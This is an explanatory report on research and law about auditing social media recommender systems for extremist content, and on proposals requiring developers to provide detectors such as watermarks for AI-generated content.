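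The study would use tests that a company was already running on New Zealand users, so it would not itself change anyone's feed. The company would only record some extra measures. An outside researcher would join its engineering team under a non-disclosure agreement, help carry out the study and confirm that the team had done it as described. The two sides would agree on the design and the form of the results in advance and then publish a scientific paper. In 2022 Knott and colleagues added that the two sides should register the hypothesis beforehand, so that the company could not report only the results it liked.

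The paper would report averages over large groups and nothing about any individual. It would show a system's effects on users without revealing how the system worked, which should protect trade secrets. This resembles the regular performance audits that the Otago researchers had wanted for high-stakes algorithms more than an explanation of why a particular post appeared.

The proposed measures were of two kinds. Endpoint metrics count contact with TVEC itself. Platforms remove such content when they find it, so a company can't leave it up to see who watches, but it can count searches for it and attempts to post it. It can also use stored logs to count earlier views of items that it identified only later. Pathway metrics measure behaviour that may lead towards extremism, such as engagement with "borderline" content that a platform demotes but does not remove. A classifier could also rate everything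 a user engages with from 0 (unrelated to TVEC) to 1 (actual TVEC). Researchers could then compare the groups' averages and how fast they changed.

Endpoint metrics are more valid, but very few users reach the endpoint. In the invented figures below, version B of a system increases each behaviour by half. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts. For rare events, this is roughly the square root of the sum of the counts. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard deviations before they stop attributing it to chance.

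| Behaviour (invented figures) | Users in each group | Version A | Version B | Difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches extremist content | 100,000 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaches extremist content | 2,000,000 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 22 |
| Engages with borderline content | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 50 |

With groups of 100,000 users, chance alone would often produce a difference in extremist content this large. With groups of two million the difference is clear, but two such groups would include most of New Zealand's population of about five million. Even an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require nearly 800,000 users in each group. One reason Knott and colleagues gave for considering pathway metrics was that they expected the differences between versions to be very small, and thought a study that counted only rare behaviour might miss them. They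 also noted that the Christchurch Call was interested in the pathways themselves.

Pathway metrics are less valid because someone who looks at borderline content may never go any further. The paper proposed checking them against old logs to see which earlier behaviour predicted later engagement with TVEC, using survival analysis, a method criminologists also use to predict reoffending. This was intended only as a check on the metrics, because a company or a state could use the same model to watch individuals. The paper also suggested testing whether a system has the same effect all along the scale. If a given amount of exposure moves users from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 0.6, it might also move them from 0.9 to 1.

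Both checks are incomplete. A behaviour can predict radicalisation without causing it, so a system that increases the behaviour may not produce more extremists. The last step, from 0.9 to 1, matters most but has the fewest users to observe. A difference on a pathway metric would be a good reason to investigate a system, but only weak evidence that it was radicalising people.

### Who decides what is harmful?

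The 2021 report separately proposes that communities in each country lead in defining hate speech and other harmful content, with those who suffer the most harm having the most say. The Disinformation Project, a team at the research centre Te Pūnaha Matatini, began to try this out by hosting a meeting in June 2021 of people from Māori, Pasifika, religious, ethnic, refugee and migrant communities, along with officials and industry bodies. Social media companies were to join later.

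Many participants had already contributed to several consultations over the previous three or four years. They were expected to do this work unpaid, and each consultation started from the beginning. In response, the team collected four years of published submissions, partly so that communities would not have to keep repeating themselves.

This kind of deliberation can also go against what most people want. The authors gave the example of Hamilton, where the city council voted 7–1 to stop fluoridating the water after a tribunal, although two referendums had suggested that most people supported fluoride. They thought an independent, scientifically literate arbiter might help. An arbiter can correct a false claim about fluoride, but is less useful when two communities disagree about whether a post is hateful. When the report came out, the project had produced recommendations on how to consult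 people, but no definition that a company could apply.

### Twitter's experiment

Twitter then released a study by Huszár and colleagues based on an internal experiment. When Twitter introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept a control group on the old one, which showed the newest tweets first. The study used data from 2020 to compare more than 11 million users in the control group with more than 46 million who had the personalised feed. Knott and colleagues used the study as a model for their own proposal.

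The personalised feed amplified every category of political content in every country studied. Its users were often more than twice as likely to see political items, and it amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones everywhere except Germany. In the United States it amplified partisan content more than centrist content. But it generally amplified tweets from far-left and far-right politicians less than those from moderates, which counts against the simplest worry, that the feed favours extreme content. Knott and colleagues replied that perhaps only a small minority of users move towards extreme content, too few to have much effect on an average over millions. They suggested separately studying users who already see some extreme content, which is sensible but doesn't provide evidence that users drift towards it.

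In talks brokered by the New Zealand government, Twitter informally offered to run the TVEC study in the same way. It wanted to combine the study with a trial of privacy software from OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, but discussions about how to do this lapsed.

A working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies founded to share information about TVEC, also listed the study among three possible pilots. Some members doubted that there was enough TVEC to measure, or that software built for product tests could measure it. Others asked whether users would have to give fresh consent. Old logs partly answer the first doubt. Knott and colleagues pointed out that Twitter's legal and privacy teams had not required further consent for the Huszár study, because the company had set up the experiment to improve its product. That reasoning may be legally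 sufficient, but most users do not know that they are in experiments. The better defence is that the study would add no new intervention to those the company was already making.

The working group recommended meetings with companies' engineers and lawyers. In November 2022, Knott and colleagues were still waiting for those meetings, and no company had run the study.

### The Christchurch Call's pilots

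New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft had already announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes in September 2022. It would support OpenMined in building tools for outside researchers. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. RNZ (2022) asked whether the initiative could achieve much without the biggest platforms. Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter soon made that company's participation uncertain too.

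The first phase ended in November 2023. *OpenMined*, an entry in the British government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, lists two platforms that used the software, LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, and four outside researchers who sent them queries. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe the process at Dailymotion. The company put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to develop their code with. The researchers submitted a question, the code and an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the submission and ran the code, and the researchers received the answer without seeing the real data.

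LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows of data, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session. The researchers analysed the data with software from OpenDP, which says that differential privacy provided a further safeguard. This method makes the answer to each query almost the same whether or not any one person's data are included. LinkedIn set a limit, or "privacy budget", on how much the queries could reveal.

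The Dailymotion pilot found that the platform's system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of the recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its content more evenly. These results describe what the systems recommended, not how the recommendations affected users or whether anyone moved towards extremism. The pilots tested a way of getting access to data and were no substitute for the study that Knott and colleagues had proposed.

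OpenMined concluded that privacy, security and trade secrets were no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. The pilots support this for companies that are willing to take part, although at the time the software still needed OpenMined's help to run on private data. Companies' willingness to cooperate remains the larger problem. Beers and Toner point out that in every deployment so far the company could refuse any question, and they want legislation that would require companies to answer important ones.

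### Narrow measures and short trials

Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems at Berkeley, worked on a project with Meta that shows another way outsiders might use access to a platform. Its researchers were trying to optimise Facebook's feed for the social support users receive instead of for engagement. Stray and colleagues thought research focused on harm was too narrow, because changing a feed alters many benefits and harms at once. They also warned that there is often no neutral feed to compare with, since showing the newest items first makes some sense on Twitter but none on YouTube or Spotify.

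Knott and colleagues accepted most of this. They compared their study to road accident statistics, which a government needs to set a sensible speed limit, although the statistics alone do not determine what the limit should be. If two versions of a system led to different amounts of engagement with TVEC, the public would at least know that the company's choices affected that engagement.

A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret. The versions a company happens to be testing may be too similar to have different effects, although offline models could help to select versions that differ more. Users in different groups also talk to each other, which makes differences between the groups harder to detect. If drift builds up slowly, a short trial may end before it is detectable. Measuring how fast each group changes would help only if the trend continues after the trial. A long-running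 control group like Twitter's, which had been in place for about four years by 2020, deals with this problem better, but few outsiders could arrange one.

### What the law can require

The European Union's Digital Services Act, agreed in 2022, requires very large platforms to assess the risk that their services spread illegal content, including how their recommender systems contribute, and to reduce the risks they find. They must also explain the main factors behind a feed and offer one that does not rely on profiling. Knott and colleagues interpreted the Act as allowing regulators to demand data from tests that a company had already run, but not to order new ones. They thought the duty to assess risks might be broad enough to allow this too.

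The Act also requires independent audits. Srba (2026) examined selected audit reports on the profiling of minors, the transparency of recommender systems and advertising that uses sensitive data. It found that the auditors' methods were inconsistent and that their evaluations of AI systems lacked technical depth. Stray had said in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* that even with full access, it was not yet clear how an audit would work or what it would report. These problems are a good argument for the kind of study Knott and colleagues designed, in which the researchers choose the comparison and the measures before they look at any results.

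In the United States, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would give researchers access to companies' internal data if the National Science Foundation approved their projects. Knott and colleagues thought this access would be enough for their study. They were warier of bills that would make companies liable for what their algorithms amplify, because amplification is hard to define without a neutral feed for comparison.

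New Zealand may also legislate. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee reported on online harm to young people and found the current law inadequate. According to Amnesty International's *Select Committee calls for online platform transparency and accountability* (2026), the committee recommended regulating recommender systems, requiring transparency about algorithms and setting up an independent national regulator for online safety. The committee thought that reform could not work without a regulator with real powers. Gavaghan and colleagues took a similar view of government algorithms in 2019.

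## The proposal to require detectors for AI-generated content

In 2023 the GPAI project that had designed the social media experiments turned to text and images generated by systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. That July, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a company should have to demonstrate a reliable detector for a new model's output before releasing the model. The company would then have to offer the detector free, so that anyone could check whether the model had produced all or part of a given item.

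Knott, by then in Wellington, led the work with Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa. Two co-authors, Eyers and Trotman, were at Otago. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, two of the best-known researchers in AI, also signed it, and Gavaghan commented on drafts from Bristol. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), a revised version, appeared in a journal that October. It extended the proposal from models that advanced the state of the art, the only ones covered in the July version, to any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) intended for public use.

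### Why developers?

Knott and colleagues base their argument on how people judge what they read. A teacher who learns that a chatbot wrote an essay has to ask how much the student understood, and an employer who learns the same about a contractor's report has to ask how carefully the contractor checked it. They accept that a machine's text may be as good as a person's, or better, but think readers need to assess it differently. In July they defended a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced something. In October they relied more on a comparison with food labels, which the law requires where buyers have a particular need for the information. The October argument is easier to defend because it does not require showing that unlabelled text wrongs every reader.

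Labels alone would not be enough, because they depend on the honesty of whoever passes the content on. A chatbot can tell its user that it is a machine, and the user can still paste its answer into an essay without saying so. Readers therefore need a way to check the content itself, which they do badly without help. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, cites a University of Reading study in which researchers submitted AI-written answers to real exams and 94% went undetected.

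Software that examines only the finished text can do better. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages during 2019, classifiers were right about 95% of the time on passages of around 200 words, but as little as 74% of the time on text from versions customised for a particular subject. Knott and colleagues expected such detectors to become less accurate as models became better at imitating people. A developer can also train a new model to remove the difference a detector relies on. The decline has not been uniform, though. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (2024), Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues called some outside detectors for images from Stable Diffusion impressively reliable.

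Knott and colleagues would make the developer responsible for providing a detector because, unlike outsiders, it can build a hidden signal into the output or keep a record of it. They saw OpenAI's staged release as a precedent, although OpenAI never made a working detector a formal condition of release and was unsure that detection would remain feasible. They hoped that a legal duty would make companies compete to build better detectors.

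### How the detectors work

A watermark in text is a pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method used for the company's chatbot, Claude, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. The choice among them normally depends on a random number, but with a watermark it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices fit it.

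In a hypothetical and much simplified case, a passage has 100 places where either of two words would do, and the key picks one each time. The watermarked passage matches the key in all 100 places, while a passage written by a person without the key would match in about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If someone rewrites the watermarked passage so that 60 of the choices become random again, it still matches in about 70 places, far above chance. If 90 become random, it matches in about 55, as would many human passages. In a passage with only five such places, even a perfect match is weak evidence of a watermark, because one in 32 human passages would match all five.

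Watermarks are therefore weak in short passages, and also in factual statements and computer code, where often only one word is right. Watermarks do not seem to make the writing worse. Google tested its method on almost 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and users rated the watermarked responses as highly as the others.

Detectors based on statistical features need no hidden signal. Some look for habits of phrasing, such as frequent use of the word "quietly", an example from Anthropic. Another method, by Mitchell and colleagues (2023), makes small changes to a passage and measures how probable each version is under a language model. Changes to text the model generated tend to make it less probable, because the original wording already had a high probability under that model. Changes to a person's text have a less consistent effect.

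The developer could also keep a private log of everything its model generates and search it as a plagiarism checker searches old essays. Knott and colleagues thought this method deserved more attention. It leaves the text unaltered, and a search that compares meanings can find a passage after someone has changed many of its words. They preferred that the law require a reliable detector without prescribing a method, since better ones might appear.

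### One tool for many models

Each developer's detector would recognise only that developer's content, but a reader usually doesn't know which model might have produced a given item. Knott and colleagues therefore proposed a tool that would send an item to the detectors for all the commonly used models and combine the results. A company, a non-profit organisation, a regulator or the developers could run it. For a long document, the tool would mark the passages that a model had probably written and show a confidence level. It could withhold a result for a very short document.

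The duty would apply to the relatively few companies that build foundation models, not to the many that build products on top of them, because the original model's detector would still work on those products' output. Spell-checkers would be exempt, as would models whose output stays inside a client company. The October paper did not settle whether the rule should apply to models already in use or to code on public repositories.

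### What "reliable" has to mean

Knott and colleagues left it to those who would interpret the law to decide what error rates were acceptable, and asked only that developers test a detector on human and AI content that was not in its training data. The error rates matter a great deal, and so does the share of AI text among the items people check. In the invented example below, a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

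| Invented figures for 1,000 essays | 10% AI-written | 1% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 100 | 10 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 95 | 9.5 |
| Human essays | 900 | 990 |
| Human essays flagged | 9 | 9.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 49% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second, a flagged student is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. For about nine in ten flags in that column to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,000 human-written essays.

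Combining detectors makes this harder. If the tool queried ten of them, and each wrongly flagged 1% of human essays independently of the others, it would flag nearly 10% of human essays. Even in the first column, little more than half of the essays it flagged would be AI-generated. A detector accurate enough to use alone may therefore be too inaccurate to include in the tool the proposal needs.

Published results often omit the rate of false flags, which a teacher would need for this calculation. Leavy, Knott and Pedreschi (2025), in *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them*, reported that Google DeepMind's watermark detector caught up to 95% of marked text, and that a tool for political images by the company TrueMedia was about 90% accurate, but neither figure gives that rate. There is some reason to expect it to be low for watermarks. A United Nations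 University page relays the argument that a person is much less likely to reproduce a specific statistical pattern by accident than to write like a chatbot.

### Evasion, open models and mixed text

The easiest way to evade a detector is to have another program paraphrase the text. Knott and colleagues conceded that this works quite well against watermarks, but cited an experiment by Krishna and colleagues in which detection using a log was more reliable. They expected a continuing arms race, and wanted the law to require a detector that works against the evasion methods in use at the time. Anthropic accepts that light editing will probably leave some of its watermark in place and that a complete rewrite will remove it. Raschka, in *Claude text watermarking*, adds that rewording with an unwatermarked model may make the text worse, since the user cannot tell which words carry the mark. Watermarks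 should therefore catch careless users much more often than determined ones. A free public detector would also let evaders keep rewriting their text until it is no longer flagged. The July report suggested limiting how often anyone could use the detector.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger problem. The person running the model controls how it picks words, so they can switch the watermark off, and the developer can't log the output because it never sees it. Knott and colleagues replied that most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones, whose licences could require users to keep the detection code, and that developers could make the code hard to remove. They also thought that the authorities would notice any model with many users. This might work for reputable companies, but they admitted that it would not stop state-sponsored groups. In 2024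 they went further and recommended preventing the open release of new frontier models, the most capable ones. That is a very large restriction to justify by its benefits for detection, and it would not affect models people had already downloaded.

A log raises a privacy problem. People ask chatbots medical questions and give them confidential drafts, and the developer would have to keep the replies for as long as it wanted to detect them. Someone could also submit a guess at a private document to see whether it matched a logged reply. Knott and colleagues specified that the log would be private, and limits on searches would help a little, but neither removes the risk that the company or a hacker will misuse it. Watermarks are better for privacy, and Anthropic's contains nothing that identifies the user or the conversation.

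The response to concerns about cost is more convincing. Companies could earn advertising revenue from their detectors, smaller ones could build on open-source tools, and governments could pay for research. Developers also have a reason to recognise generated text, since a model can deteriorate if trained indiscriminately on it. Anthropic reports that its watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds nothing to the price of using the model.

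Much writing now involves both a person and an AI, which makes it harder to classify. The October paper would treat a document as human-written if the AI's suggestions were sparse and as AI-generated if they were dense. In 2024 the authors added that only the developer can see the prompts and so distinguish a request to write an essay from a request to tidy one up. The developer could leave the watermark out when the person had done much of the work.

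Anthropic's watermark applies to whatever words Claude chooses, so it cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that it flags text Claude has only proofread, although Anthropic says a light edit may contain too few of Claude's words to register. Bologa describes an analyst who spends a week on the research and argument, then asks a chatbot to make the English sound natural. The chatbot may end up choosing every word. Seeing the analyst's prompts would help, but they would not show how much thinking the analyst had done beforehand.

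### European and Californian law

The closest legal equivalent is Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be as effective and reliable as technically feasible, taking cost into account. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date, and older systems had until 2 December to comply.

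The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. According to the code, independent experts wrote it and it adds no obligations to the Act. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral, according to the European Commission (2026). The code excludes texts of under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, according to the UNU page.

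The Act is weaker than the proposal in two ways. It does not require developers to demonstrate a detector before release, and it has not so far given the public a free detector for text. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic offers everyone a free checker for files, but only eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational bodies, can apply to use its text detector. Anthropic regards this as consistent with the code and plans to widen access. For now, an ordinary reader who doubts an article cannot check it, which is the case Knott and colleagues most wanted to cover.

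Managing IP's *Transparency obligations for machines or people* points out that the European Commission suggested detection tools would satisfy the duty to inform people under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, but did not explain how a tool would inform them by the time they first see the content.

California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the proposal in that it requires large providers to offer detection tools. They must also embed information about origin in AI-generated images, video and audio. But the law leaves out text, which was the main subject of the 2023 papers. California passed it in 2024 and later delayed its start from January to August 2026. New Zealand, whose ministers prefer to rely on existing law, has no equivalent.

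European law may still affect what New Zealanders read. In 2024 Knott and colleagues predicted that companies would use the same generators inside and outside Europe, which would extend the European rules to other countries. Anthropic has since applied its watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

### Did the proposal influence these laws?

Knott, one of the proposal's authors, stated in his 2024 slides *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content* that the EU had incorporated the proposal into the AI Act. He thought it had probably also helped to shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Leavy, Knott and Pedreschi repeated the claim about the EU in 2025. The 2024 paper made a slightly more modest claim, giving some of the credit to allied efforts.

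Knott's evidence for the American claim is that Bengio and Russell testified at a Senate hearing whose findings fed into the order. This shows that senators heard from two of the proposal's authors, but not that the proposal changed the order's text. The order asked officials for reports and guidance on labelling and detection but did not require companies to supply detectors. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

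The evidence that the proposal influenced European law is mixed. In October 2023 the authors described an amendment by the European Parliament as making some reference to their proposal. But Parliament had adopted the amendment on 14 June, before the July report came out, and the report discusses it. Only an earlier draft or conversations with the authors could have influenced legislators. The final Act is closer to the proposal because it requires content to be detectable, and its preamble's list of possible methods includes logging, which the authors had promoted when most people were discussing watermarks.

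Similar ideas were already circulating, however. China had issued rules in 2022 requiring providers to mark generated content, and a widely publicised open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for watermarking in early 2023. The proposal may well have contributed to the European rule, but none of the evidence cited for its influence shows that the rule would have been different without it.

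### Duties for media and search companies

Once the Act was final, Eyers and Trotman returned to the subject with co-authors in the 2024 paper, which considered who should have to use reliable detectors if developers supplied them. They expected schools and many businesses to adopt detectors to protect their reputations, and concentrated on companies that spread content to the public.

Newspapers and broadcasters should check everything they publish and clearly label what is AI-generated. The AI Act waives its labelling duty for text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Knott and colleagues objected to this waiver, citing the Otago group's work on automation bias, because an editor with a lot of fluent AI text to review may not read it closely. The objection is strong because the waiver relies on the kind of human check that their earlier research found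 unreliable.

Social media companies have less reason to act voluntarily, so the proposal would require them by law to scan all posts. They would label AI-generated posts, reduce the reach of users who post them in bulk for advertising revenue, and remove networks of fake accounts. Users could choose to see no AI content. Search engines would leave out sites that publish a lot of AI content without identifying it. Both kinds of company would report how much AI content they found, and media companies would warn their users whenever detection was not working.

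One argument for the proposal is that these measures raise fewer problems of free speech than ordinary moderation. On this view, a user who posts something that a machine wrote from scratch has spread it but not expressed it. This is doubtful, because people often express a view by sharing words they did not write, such as a newspaper article or a petition. A label would leave the post in place, but reducing its reach would limit what the user can say to others.

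Detectors would also produce many more false flags on a platform than in a classroom. If people wrote 100 million posts a day, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would mislabel 100,000 of them. Knott and colleagues therefore wanted developers to focus on reducing false flags, even if that meant missing some AI content, and to check whether the errors affected some groups more than others.
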